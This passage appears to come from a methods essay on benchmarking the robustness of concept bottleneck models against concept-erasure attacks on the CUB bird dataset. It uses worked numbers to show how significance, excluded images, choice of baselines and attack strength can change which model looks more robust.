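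AGAIN's 32-point lead over the retrained CBM is many times the spread between runs, so it hardly needs a significance test. Its 5.8-point lead over MBM on CUB is less secure. If the paper's bracketed figures are standard deviations between runs, MBM's is 6.7 points, and the difference would not be significant in an unpaired test on four runs.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to the procedure, except that their repetitions varied the images and not the training.

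Undisclosed exclusions can make one model look more robust than another even when an attack works equally well on both. Suppose an attack erases 20% of the concepts on 600 easy images and 60% on 400 hard ones, for both models, but each model is scored only on the images it classifies correctly. The first model classifies all the easy images and 300 of the hard ones correctly, so its average is 33%. The second classifies only the easy images correctly, so its average is 20%. The second model looks more robust because it is less accurate on the hard images.

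Sinha and colleagues' filter probably removed more of the difficult images for their robustly trained model than for the joint CBM, which misclassified fewer birds.

### How the verdict can reverse

Suppose a new concept model loses 40% of its concepts to the erasure attack on CUB, at the budget Sinha and colleagues used. Whether this is a good result depends on which of their models the new model's paper uses as baselines.

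| Baseline | Concepts erased | New model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 66% | 26 points better |
| Sequential CBM | 56% | 16 points better |
| Joint CBM with robust training | 32% | 8 points worse |
| Hybrid CBM with robust training | 23% | 17 points worse |

A paper that includes only the joint CBM as a baseline could truthfully report that its architecture cuts erasure by more than a third. If it also included the last row, readers could compare the same 40% with the result of an existing training method, which does better without a new architecture.

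The reversal may not be final, because the two CBMs also differ in accuracy. The robustly trained hybrid CBM misclassified 28% of the birds and the joint CBM 19%. If the new model's error is also close to 19%, it offers a compromise between accuracy and robustness that neither CBM provides. If its error is 28%, the robustly trained CBM is better on erasure and no less accurate.

The strength of the search could change the order again, since the 23% is only a lower bound. Testing the new model with a stronger search and comparing the result with the 23% copied from the older paper could wrongly rank the new model behind the baseline. A weaker search would favor the new model. The tester therefore has to rerun the baseline with the same search, budget and images.

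The most informative addition would be the new architecture with robust training. A hybrid CBM goes from 59% without robust training to 23% with it. If the new model goes from 40% to about 23%, its architecture helps only without robust training. If it falls to 10%, the architecture and the training both help. A comparison with the joint CBM alone would not reveal either result.
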